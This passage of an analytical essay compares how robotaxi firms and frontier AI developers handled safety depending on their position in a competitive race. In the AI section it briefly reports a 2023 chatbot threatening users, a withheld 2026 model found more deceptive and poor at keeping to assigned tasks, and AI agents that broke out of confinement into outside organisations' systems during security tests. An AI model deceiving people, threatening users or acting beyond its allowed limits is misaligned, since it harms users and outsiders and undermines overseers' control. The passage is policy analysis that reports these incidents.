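| Cruise | One year, but ahead on paid driverless rides in San Francisco | GM's backing, with heavy losses | Dropped: full reporting to NHTSA. Unclear: pace of expansion | Quinn Emanuel's report | High on reporting, low on expansion |
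| Tesla | Just over five years | $43.5 billion in June 2026 | Mixed: used monitors for seven months and expanded late, but left the driver's seat empty and certified the Cybercab itself | Electrek, The Standard, NHTSA | Medium on events, low on motives |
| Zoox | About five years | Amazon's backing | Kept: paused after a crash and waited for an exemption before charging | Roy, recall records | Medium |
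| Motional | Six years | Cut in 2024, then close to $1 billion from Hyundai | Kept: delayed driverless rides by two years | Company statements | Low |
| Avride | Still using monitors in May 2026 | Backing from Uber and the cloud company Nebius | Kept: monitor in the driver's seat. Training unknown | The Machine Record | Too little public to judge |
| Argo AI | Closed before opening a driverless service | More than $3 billion, then no new investors | Unknown | Ford's statement | Too little public to judge |
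| Apple | Closed before any road test without a human at the wheel | Ample | Kept: human at the wheel. Otherwise unknown | News reports | Too little public to judge |
| Aurora | Not comparable, since it ran trucks | More than $1 billion in 2024 | Kept: delayed its launch to finish validation | Company statements | Low |

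## Whether race position explains the difference between firms

Race position may explain some of the difference between Waymo, Uber and Cruise, but there isn't enough evidence to separate its effect from those of several other causes. With only three firms, the difference could be due to chance, and a single death doesn't show whose cars were more dangerous. Comparing each firm with itself at different times is a better test, and it mostly counts against the idea that firms get more careless as they fall further behind.

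### How easily chance produces the pattern

If two of the three firms cut safety corners for reasons unrelated to their rank, the careful firm has a one-in-three chance of being the leader.

Adding the other trailing firms weakens the pattern unless most of them also cut corners. The table shows how often the leader would be careful by chance. The six-firm rows leave out Aurora because it turned to trucks, and Apple, Argo AI and Avride because too little is public about them.

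| Firms counted | Firms coded as cutting corners | Chance that the leader is careful by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Uber, Cruise | Uber, Cruise | 33% |
| Those three plus Tesla, Zoox and Motional | Uber, Cruise | 67% |
| The same six | Uber, Cruise, Tesla | 50% |
| All ten | Uber, Cruise | 80% |
| All ten | All nine trailing firms | 10% |

Even the last row, which is based on the worst assumptions about firms with decent records such as Zoox, doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. With one leader, the chance can't be lower than one divided by the number of firms, so this test would need at least 20 firms to meet that standard.

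Ranking all six firms doesn't help much in showing whether race position explains who cut corners. In order of when they opened a driverless service, the firms are Waymo, Cruise, Zoox, Tesla, Motional and Uber, which never opened one. The two that cut corners, Cruise and Uber, are second and sixth, so their places add up to 8. Two places picked at random would add up to 8 or more 40% of the time. If Tesla also cut corners, the three firms' places add up to 12, and three random places would add up to 12 or more 35% of the time.

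Two other coding choices would remove the pattern. If Waymo's return to freeways in July 2026 counts as cutting a corner, the leader wasn't careful either. If race position is measured by driverless miles in San Francisco, Cruise was the leader when it left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA.

### One death in about eight million miles

Waymo (2018) announced that its cars had driven five million miles on public roads by February 2018. They had killed nobody, and Motor Authority reported in July that they had driven eight million miles without a major crash.

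Uber's fleet had driven an estimated total of roughly three million miles before the Tempe crash. It drove 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 and just over 20,000 a week by early March, according to Fortune (2017). Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the fleet passed one million miles within the pilot's first year, which ended in fall 2017. At the 84,000 miles a week it was driving by late 2017, it would have added about two million more before the crash.

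If the two firms' cars were equally dangerous per mile, there would be a 38% chance that a single death involved an Uber car rather than a Waymo. If Uber's cars were ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 86%. An Uber death is therefore only 2.3 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first. Someone who initially thought the two assumptions equally likely should now be about 70% confident that Uber's cars were ten times as dangerous.

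Waymo's clean record was almost no evidence of safety at that point. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a benchmark of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Cars ten times as deadly would still have had a 58% chance of killing nobody in five million miles.

Uber's crash is a bit more informative. Cars as safe as human drivers would have had only a 3% chance of killing anyone in three million miles, so Uber's were probably more dangerous than ordinary traffic. But people would have made the same calculation for whichever company had the first death, and with dozens of companies testing, the chance that at least one would have a fatal crash through bad luck was higher than 3%.

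*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers' precautions justify some confidence before the car is on the road, and how much the miles add depends heavily on that initial confidence. When comparing Uber and Waymo, then, evidence about operators and test results should count for more than a single crash.

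Minor crashes are more common, but many result from other people's mistakes. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, and the test car hit something in only two.

Accident research also helps explain how a careless firm can look safe for years. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every defense has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Suppose a company has four independent defenses, each of which misses one hazard in ten. One hazard in 10,000 gets through all four, but if the company drops one defense, one in 1,000 gets through. If its cars meet 100 hazards a year, the company has a 99% chance of a year without an accident with all four defenses, and still about a 90% chance with three.

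It therefore makes more sense to count missing defenses than crashes. Uber does badly by that measure, because by March 2018 it had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and restricted its own system's, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators.

### Other explanations

**Weaker technology.** Uber's cars could have been more dangerous than Waymo's even if both firms had been equally careful. In early 2017 Uber's cars averaged about a mile between disengagements. Uber also trailed other laggards. Nissan's cars averaged 146 miles, and BMW, Tesla and Mercedes also did better than Uber, according to IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show*.

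Worse software is a reason to keep more people in the car, so weak technology doesn't excuse removing the second operator, even if it can explain a crash. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at catching the failures of a system that rarely fails. Waymo's operators may therefore have been more likely to lose concentration than Uber's, because they had to intervene less often.

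Leadership and culture may also explain some of the difference between firms. In its letter to NHTSA about the crash, the NTSB named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a safety issue. Morris reported that the leadership of Uber's self-driving unit was troubled and that many engineers had left. Levandowski's record at Google and Uber suggests that individuals matter.

But Uber removed the second operator after Levandowski and Kalanick had left. Most of the unit's managers stayed while Uber brought in its reforms, so the same people behaved differently once their circumstances changed.

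**A patient, rich parent company.** Waymo had Alphabet's money, and some airline research suggests that money helps safety. A 2005 study by Raghavan and Rhoades, reviewed by Savage, covered 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 and, like Rose's work, linked lower profits to more accidents, more clearly at regional airlines than at major ones. But a 1997 study of 120 Canadian airlines found that, among small airlines, higher profit margins went with more accidents, although those with large debts and negative equity were also less safe.

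The robotaxi record is just as mixed. Money determines how long a firm can afford to wait, but not whether it will. Zoox, funded by Amazon, paused after a crash, but Motional also delayed when it was short of money. Cruise had GM's backing and still misreported its crash.

Arizona's lax rules made it easier for Uber to run its tests badly. State officials told the NTSB that they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum. But Waymo was testing around Phoenix under the same rules, and Cruise's crash happened in California, which regulated the industry more closely. Uber had also moved its cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations, so testing under lax rules was partly its own choice.

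**Investor deadlines.** In November 2017 Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, with deliveries to start as soon as 2019. *Uber Exec* (Huddleston, 2017) quoted an executive as saying the company was "moving as aggressively as we can". Uber was also planning to launch a service in Arizona and sell shares to the public. Savage suggests that an airline might similarly skimp on safety to raise its share price or attract a buyer.

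However, Waymo was in a hurry too, so neither a launch date nor a high weekly mileage distinguishes it from Uber. Waymo planned to launch its own ride service in 2018 and was speeding up its testing, according to Electronics360 (2018). It drove its fifth million miles in just under three months, or about 80,000 miles a week, which was close to Uber's pace at the time.

**Better detection of failures.** Google learned from its videos of people in self-driving cars, while Uber rarely checked its own. This is a real difference in care, with no obvious connection to position in the race. But Waymo may look better partly because its internal files, unlike Uber's and Cruise's, have mostly stayed private.

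Some of these explanations could be ways in which trailing makes a firm careless. For example, being behind added to the pressure on Uber's managers to stage a good demonstration. Comparing only firms with similar deadlines and leaders would hide these effects.

### The counterargument from aviation

Savage doubts that competition usually makes airlines less safe, and finds no general race to the bottom. He cites research showing that similar airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records.

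His model gives one reason. Let S be the probability that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) the cost of the precautions needed to reach that level, and D the airline's own loss from a crash. The expected safety cost of a flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Precautions get more expensive as S approaches 1, so this total is lowest at some intermediate level of safety. For example, if a crash would cost the airline $500 million, it saves money by buying any precaution that cuts the risk of a crash by one in a million for less than $500 a flight. Competition gives the airline no reason to go below the cheapest level of safety, because doing so would raise its total costs.

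This is a good objection to race models that leave out a firm's losses from its own disasters, which were huge at Cruise.

Savage allows for exceptions. An airline close to bankruptcy may not expect to be around to pay for a crash. New airlines may spend too little on safety because they lack experience. US airlines that started in the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, but those that started in the early 1990s were. Managers also find it hard to resist cutting safety spending when nobody can say how much risk the cut adds.

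Every robotaxi firm was new to the business, and Uber's lack of a safety manager looks like inexperience. Its removal of the second operator also fits Savage's point about cuts with no measurable downside.

But the comparison with airlines has limits. An airline that spends an extra year training its pilots doesn't lose its routes forever, whereas a robotaxi executive may believe that the first firm into a city will keep it. Passengers also don't punish airlines much for crashes. One US study that Savage cites found that an airline lost only about 10% to 15% of a single month's traffic after a crash. Strict regulation probably did a lot to keep airlines' safety records similar, and robotaxi firms faced much less of it.

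### Whether carelessness determined rank

Carelessness can turn a firm into a laggard. Two months after the Tempe crash, Uber moved to close its program there and laid off 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). Cruise fell far behind Waymo within about a year of its own crash. A ranking made today would put both firms near the bottom even if they had been leading before their crashes. Savage points out the same problem in airline research, where it isn't always clear whether weak finances cause crashes or crashes weaken finances.

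The solution is to rank firms by where they stood before they dropped a precaution. Uber was already well behind in March 2017, when its cars still had two operators, so it was behind before it removed one of them. Cruise's rank is less clear. It was second to Waymo on California's disengagement figures for 2017, but by 2023 it was ahead in San Francisco.

Caution can also make a firm lose its lead, as Waymo's slow expansion may have done for a while in San Francisco. If this happens often, many laggards will have fallen behind because they were careful, and comparing them with leaders will make trailing look safer than it is.

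Both effects can appear in the same race. Imagine four firms with equal technology, two careful and two careless, whose behavior doesn't depend on their rank. The careless firms skip some tests and get a year ahead. Then both have terrible crashes and close, which leaves the careful firms in front. Someone who compared the firms before the crashes would wrongly conclude that leading makes firms careless, and someone who compared them afterwards would wrongly conclude that trailing does.

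### The same firm at different times

Comparing a firm with its own past removes some of these problems, because a firm's owner and culture usually change less over a few years than they vary between firms. When Rose compared airlines this way, the link between profits and accidents got stronger.

| Firm | Further behind | Closer or ahead | Main things that also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | December 2018: put two operators in each car and tested on a slow one-mile loop | Late 2017: removed the second operator while its software was improving | The crash, the investigation and the loss of Arizona |
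| Cruise | 2019: postponed its launch to do more testing | 2023: expanded quickly and misreported a crash | Its chief executive and its technology |
| Waymo | 2022 to 2023: behind Cruise on San Francisco permits, with no known dropped precaution | July 2026: far ahead nationally, and returned to freeways before its fix worked | Its size, its investors and the roads it used |

Uber and Cruise seem to have been more careful when they were further behind, and none of the three firms was clearly less careful. This is weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The crash also badly confounds the comparison for Uber. The comparison for Cruise is better because its 2019 delay came before any scandal, though its cars may not have been ready to launch anyway.

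These comparisons count against the claim that firms cut more corners as they fall further behind. They fit slightly better with models in which a close challenger takes the most risks. They can't test whether a laggard is less careful than the leader at the same moment, because that requires comparing two firms. The evidence that laggards are less careful than leaders comes mostly from Uber in late 2017.

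### Evidence from documents

One good document could be stronger evidence than all these comparisons. Social scientists who study single cases use process tracing, which means looking for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect. Evidence is strong if it would be surprising under any other explanation. Kalanick's desire to win is weak evidence, because many ambitious executives at leading firms want to win too.

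The best evidence that race position influenced a decision would be a message written beforehand, by someone with a say in it, that named both the precaution and the rival. No such message is public for any of the three firms. An example would be an Uber manager writing that Waymo was about to go driverless in Phoenix and that Uber therefore had to manage with one operator per car.

Uber gets a fairly high grade for haste and a low one for rivalry. Uber said it removed the second operator partly to field more test cars, but it didn't mention Waymo. It gave that explanation after the crash, when it had a strong reason to make the decision sound routine.

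Cruise gets a low grade. The claim that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo comes from unnamed insiders and concerns the pace of expansion, which isn't clearly a cut corner. The misreporting is very well documented, but the messages Quinn Emanuel published are about the press and regulators. The law firm collected many documents, so the lack of any reference to Waymo as a motive is evidence that competition with Waymo didn't motivate the misreporting, though only mild evidence because the firm wasn't investigating competition.

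We can't judge Waymo's recent conduct because its internal documents about the freeway problems are not public. The one well-described case of Waymo cutting corners, Levandowski's 2011 test drives, happened when it had no close rival. Knowing why Waymo was careful would also help. A memo in which managers agreed to keep safety operators longer because no competitor was close would support the race explanation about as well as a memo showing recklessness at Uber.

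Tesla did name competition as its reason for redacting crash descriptions, but the redactions removed no precaution from its cars.

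## Leading and trailing developers of frontier AI

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, the three developers with the best models also had the three best safety ratings, a closer match between rank and safety than any in the robotaxi record. But the ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the three leaders are so close in capability that the lead changed twice in about three weeks that fall.

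### Safety ratings by rank

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models described earlier.

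The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures capability with a single score that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The last column shows each company's best score on October 27, 2026.

| Company | Safety score | Grade | Change since late 2025 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | None | 58 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ | 57 |
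| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | None | 50 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D | 50 or below |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Down from D | 32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | None | 50 or below |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Down from D | 50 or below |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Down from D | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | New to the index | 50 or below |

If safety had nothing to do with capability, the same three companies would top both lists about one time in 84, so chance is a much weaker explanation here than it was for robotaxis. The pattern looks like the version of Armstrong's model in which each team knows only its own capability and the weakest team is the least careful.

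This pattern depends partly on the choice of companies, however. The institute wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time of selection. Without DeepSeek and Mistral, the odds of a match by chance rise to one in 35. The index also leaves out Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, well above Z.ai and DeepSeek.

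Experience might explain the ranking. The three leaders have worked on AI safety for years and have large teams that write the kinds of documents the experts read. Money doesn't explain it well, since Meta is very rich but scored half as much as Anthropic.

The grades also apply the same standard to every company, however dangerous its models are. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, and a company with much weaker models has less to guard against. Anthropic with a C+ could therefore leave the public in more danger than Mistral with an F, just as a robotaxi firm with worse software can take a bigger risk by following the leader's schedule.

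### What the ratings miss

The index partly measures openness. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and xAI, which had answered before, didn't this time. Some of its fall from a D to an F may therefore come from not answering the survey rather than from a change in its precautions. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized, but a company can disagree with that statement without dropping any precaution.

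Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. The index then criticized OpenAI because its disclosure showed that outsiders had finished testing only after employees were already using the model widely. Companies that said nothing avoided this criticism. The robotaxi record is similarly biased against Uber and Cruise because investigators opened their files.

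The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report or see how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, and that it may undervalue safety culture. A bigger omission for the claim about laggards is that the index shows which precautions companies describe, but not whether a company skipped one to catch up or had never thought it necessary.

Changes over time are a little more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and by November users ranked a Meta model among the four best. Meta's rise would fit a model in which a laggard becomes more careful as it catches up. But reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership, and a change of a third of a grade is small, especially since the panel had also gained a member.

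### How often the leader changed

24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reports that Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' ranking on September 1. Anthropic was also first on October 27, one point ahead of OpenAI and eight ahead of Google. Google took the lead the next day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that Anthropic was first again by November 17, with OpenAI second.

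Other rankings differ on who leads. Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous answers, ranked Google first in the week to November 22, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

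| Date in 2026 | Ranking | First | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI 57, Google 50 |
| October 28 | Artificial Analysis | Google, 59 | Anthropic 58 |
| November 18 | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI 62, Google 61 |
| November 16 to 22 | Arena | Google, 1,527 | Meta 1,511 |
| November 26 | GDPx | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google behind |

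In the second half of November, three rankings had three different leaders. They also differed below first place. According to IT之家, Arena's top eight in the week to November 15 included five models from Anthropic, two from Google and one from Meta, but none from OpenAI. Two days later, OpenAI was second on Artificial Analysis' list with a new model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly ahead of Mistral, but whether Anthropic leads Google depends on the week and the test. This makes it harder to explain the safety grades by race position. The difference between Anthropic's and Google's safety scores, 2.66 and 2.01 respectively, is weak evidence about the effect of leading.

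### The chatbot launches of 2023

The best-documented case of AI companies hurrying because of a rival is from 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had a small share of the search market. On February 7, 2023, it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know "we made them [Google] dance".

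Within days, the chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush out the technology before training it further. If the report is right, Microsoft released the chatbot against the advice of the model's developer, which comes close to cutting a safety corner.

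Google's response is better evidence because it includes a document from before the launch. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, according to a company presentation. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers on her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Google said a wider group of executives had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

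Google had published principles and review procedures for AI, but it decided to accept more risk after a competitor surprised it, as a race model would predict. No public document from Uber, Cruise or Waymo links a change in safety standards to a rival this directly.

Google was less clearly a laggard. It dominated search, and its researchers had invented the design behind ChatGPT, so it was behind only in offering a chatbot to the public. Microsoft was far behind in search but had access to OpenAI's best model. Neither was a weak firm taking a risk that was unlikely to succeed. OpenAI had also hurried, although it was ahead. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT quickly partly because its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. The claim that laggards are the careless ones therefore fits this episode less well than the models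 in which close competition makes everyone less careful.

Some mistakes also hurt the companies. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its first advertisement. But investors were reacting to a poor product, not a lapse in safety.

### Trailing developers in 2026

Of the trailing companies in the safety index, Elon Musk's xAI looks most like the careless laggard. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing a model. Reviewers also cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualized images of people, including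 minors.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run fuller tests than xAI, so xAI went without precautions that its rivals normally took. There is no evidence that it did so to save time. It may object to restrictions on principle, since it has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". xAI is also not behind on everything. In October its Grok 4.7 beat Google's newest model on a test of office work in Artificial Analysis' index.

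Other trailing companies behaved differently. Reviewers found that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and credited it with being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not. Z.ai has the same capability score as DeepSeek and nearly twice the safety score. Both companies are Chinese, so country and rank can't explain the difference.

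Microsoft is an even clearer exception. It is one of the world's richest companies, but its own models trail those of the leading developers. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had drafted a code of conduct that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around a rule.

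These rules could make Microsoft's models less capable, since a model that stops when it meets a restriction will finish fewer tasks. They have not done so, because Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company also profits from OpenAI's models through its stake and its cloud business, so it has less need for its own models to win. Still, Microsoft hurried in 2023, when it saw a chance to overtake Google in search, and proposed strict rules in 2026, when it had little chance of leading in models soon. Uber and Cruise also seem to have been more careful when they were further behind.

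### What the leaders did in 2026

The leading developers gave up some precautions in 2026 and accepted some costly delays. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

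These four companies also rank highest in the safety index. The overlap is partly because a company can only weaken a pledge it has made, and DeepSeek and Mistral have never published a safety framework. But the retreat does show that a company can lead the field, have a better safety record than its rivals, and still drop its own rules. It is debatable whether this counts as cutting a corner, since Anthropic changed its rule openly before it needed to apply it, while Cruise left out information that a rule in force required.

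The same company also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

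OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had fallen short in OpenAI's safety tests. On October 27, OpenAI was one point behind Anthropic with an older model, so Astra might have put it first. Armstrong's race model predicts that a company that close to its rival will cut back on safety, but OpenAI did the opposite.

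The decision is less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its assigned tasks, faults that customers would also have disliked. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and came second anyway.

Leading companies also had serious accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests, according to the companies, the evaluation group METR and press reports. The developers had meant to confine these agents, but the tests harmed outsiders, much as a robotaxi can hurt a pedestrian during testing, before the company has sold a ride.

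Breaking into a well-defended system takes a capable model, which the leaders have, and trailing companies may not have noticed or reported similar events, so the list of companies is not a ranking of carelessness. The incidents are still evidence against the idea that a lead is enough to make a developer careful. All of the incidents happened after the index stopped collecting evidence in June.

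### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety policies let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 policy revision that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. In 2026 a reviewer for the safety index wrote that the policy still left room for adjustments "contingent upon competitor behaviors".

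There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a company already offers a model that helps amateurs make weapons, without safeguards, a second company's safeguards prevent little harm because anyone who wants that help can go to the first. Keeping the safeguards might also move customers to the less careful company.

The objection to such a clause is that one careless company can loosen the rules for everyone. If four developers have the clause and a fifth, with a tiny share of the market, releases an unprotected model, all four may lower their safeguards. In most race models, a laggard endangers others by winning or by causing an accident itself, but here it could do so by changing what the leaders' policies permit. Reviewers described the principle behind the policies as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and warned that it encourages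 a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

Anthropic's clause, by contrast, makes restraint depend on being ahead. TIME reported in February that, under the new policy, the company promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This resembles the case in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The condition is hard to apply when three rankings name three different leaders, because a company that wanted to avoid a delay could cite the ranking in which it came second.

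### Who supported slowing down

If leaders can pause without losing their lead, they should be willing to pause alone. Laggards should support a pause for the leaders while continuing their own development if they gain when others pause. The 2026 debate provides some evidence for the claim about laggards and very little for the one about leaders.

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of them offered to pause first, and the proposals included no criteria for starting or ending a pause.

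More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. In November, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause.

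Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as insisting that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so." It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who in August stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If the race is between countries, Zuckerberg's position fits the prediction about laggards fairly well, except that he and Trump believe their country is ahead.

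Elon Musk runs a trailing company, xAI, and would gain if the three leaders slowed down. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. But he had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded xAI, so his motive for signing is unclear.

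Who gains from a pause depends on its terms. If only the leader pauses, the others can catch up, but a pause on identical terms for everyone preserves the ranking, which benefits the leader. These incentives make Sacks's complaint plausible, even if Amodei is sincere. It resembles the complaint that Waymo's proposed industry standards would favor Waymo.

A leading developer seems willing to wait longer when its rivals must wait too. Amodei proposed that the law make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Gan's model predicts a gap of this kind, since a company that slows down alone gives up part of the prize and its rivals slow down only partway.

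The six-week training delay is also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could matter more for Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in seven weeks, during which Google's best score rose from 50 to 61. At that rate, Google would close Anthropic's four-point lead in under three weeks. This comparison is rough, because Google may have been releasing work it had saved up, and a delay in pretraining affects products months later. It still suggests that no developer had a large enough lead in late 2026 to pause for long and stay ahead.

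### Do the models' conditions hold?

The gap among the top three developers is small, and much easier to see than the gap between robotaxi firms. Anyone can buy access to most rivals' models, and testers publish scores within days. Armstrong's race model predicts that leaders will be careless when the gap is small and visible. The weakened pledges fit that prediction, but the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

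Testers can only score the models that companies let them use. Google went more than seven months without a new large model, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then recorded a 23-point gain over Google's previous one, which put the company back among the top three. For months, rivals would have thought Google was further behind than it was. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a false belief about the gap can cause as much haste as a real gap.

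The robotaxi race provides only a little evidence about frontier AI developers. Uber was too far behind Waymo to resemble Google or OpenAI. Cruise in 2023 is the closest match to them, but its worst documented lapse had no clear link to competition with Waymo. Uber is a better comparison for trailing developers such as Mistral.

**Value of winning.** Some people believe that the first country to develop AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this belief could itself set off a race. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop such AI first. Trump has claimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" No robotaxi executive expected a prize that large. Uber's Kalanick feared for his company, and several robotaxi firms can operate profitably in the same country.

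So far, leading in AI has not been decisive. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, and four years later its rivals have caught up. People who expect a decisive race reply that the decisive moment will come when AI systems can improve themselves without human help, and past rankings cannot be used to refute this. Enmity probably differs too, depending on the rival. An American developer might not mind much if another American company won, but might find a Chinese victory intolerable. Rendall and his coauthors think, however, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

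Robotaxis therefore can't show how companies would behave with so much at stake, though they do show that an executive can misjudge how decisive a race is and hurry anyway. If higher stakes increase haste, as assumed in the models, AI developers face more pressure than the robotaxi record suggests.

AI developers already face consequences for some of the damage they cause. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order, like California's suspension of Cruise, keeps a company's product off the market while its competitors carry on. For harms of this size, the robotaxi record suggests that the threat of losing a market can make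 a company more careful wherever it stands in the race.

Rendall and his coauthors argue that losing control of a very powerful AI system could endanger everyone, whichever country or company was responsible. This is the shared hazard in Armstrong's model, which fits AI much better than it fits cars. A developer would count its own share of the loss but not everyone else's, and lawsuits or suspensions might come too late to matter. Uber improved its precautions after one death because it survived and had regulators watching it, so we can learn little from its experience about a disaster that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

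Robotaxis are more informative about who can cause harm before the race is over. The 2026 break-ins, like the Tempe crash, happened during tests, so a developer can endanger other people without winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension, which also counts the danger from the loser's tests, moderately strong competitors can be more dangerous than the weakest. That could be true of AI as well, since a model has to be fairly capable to break into anything.
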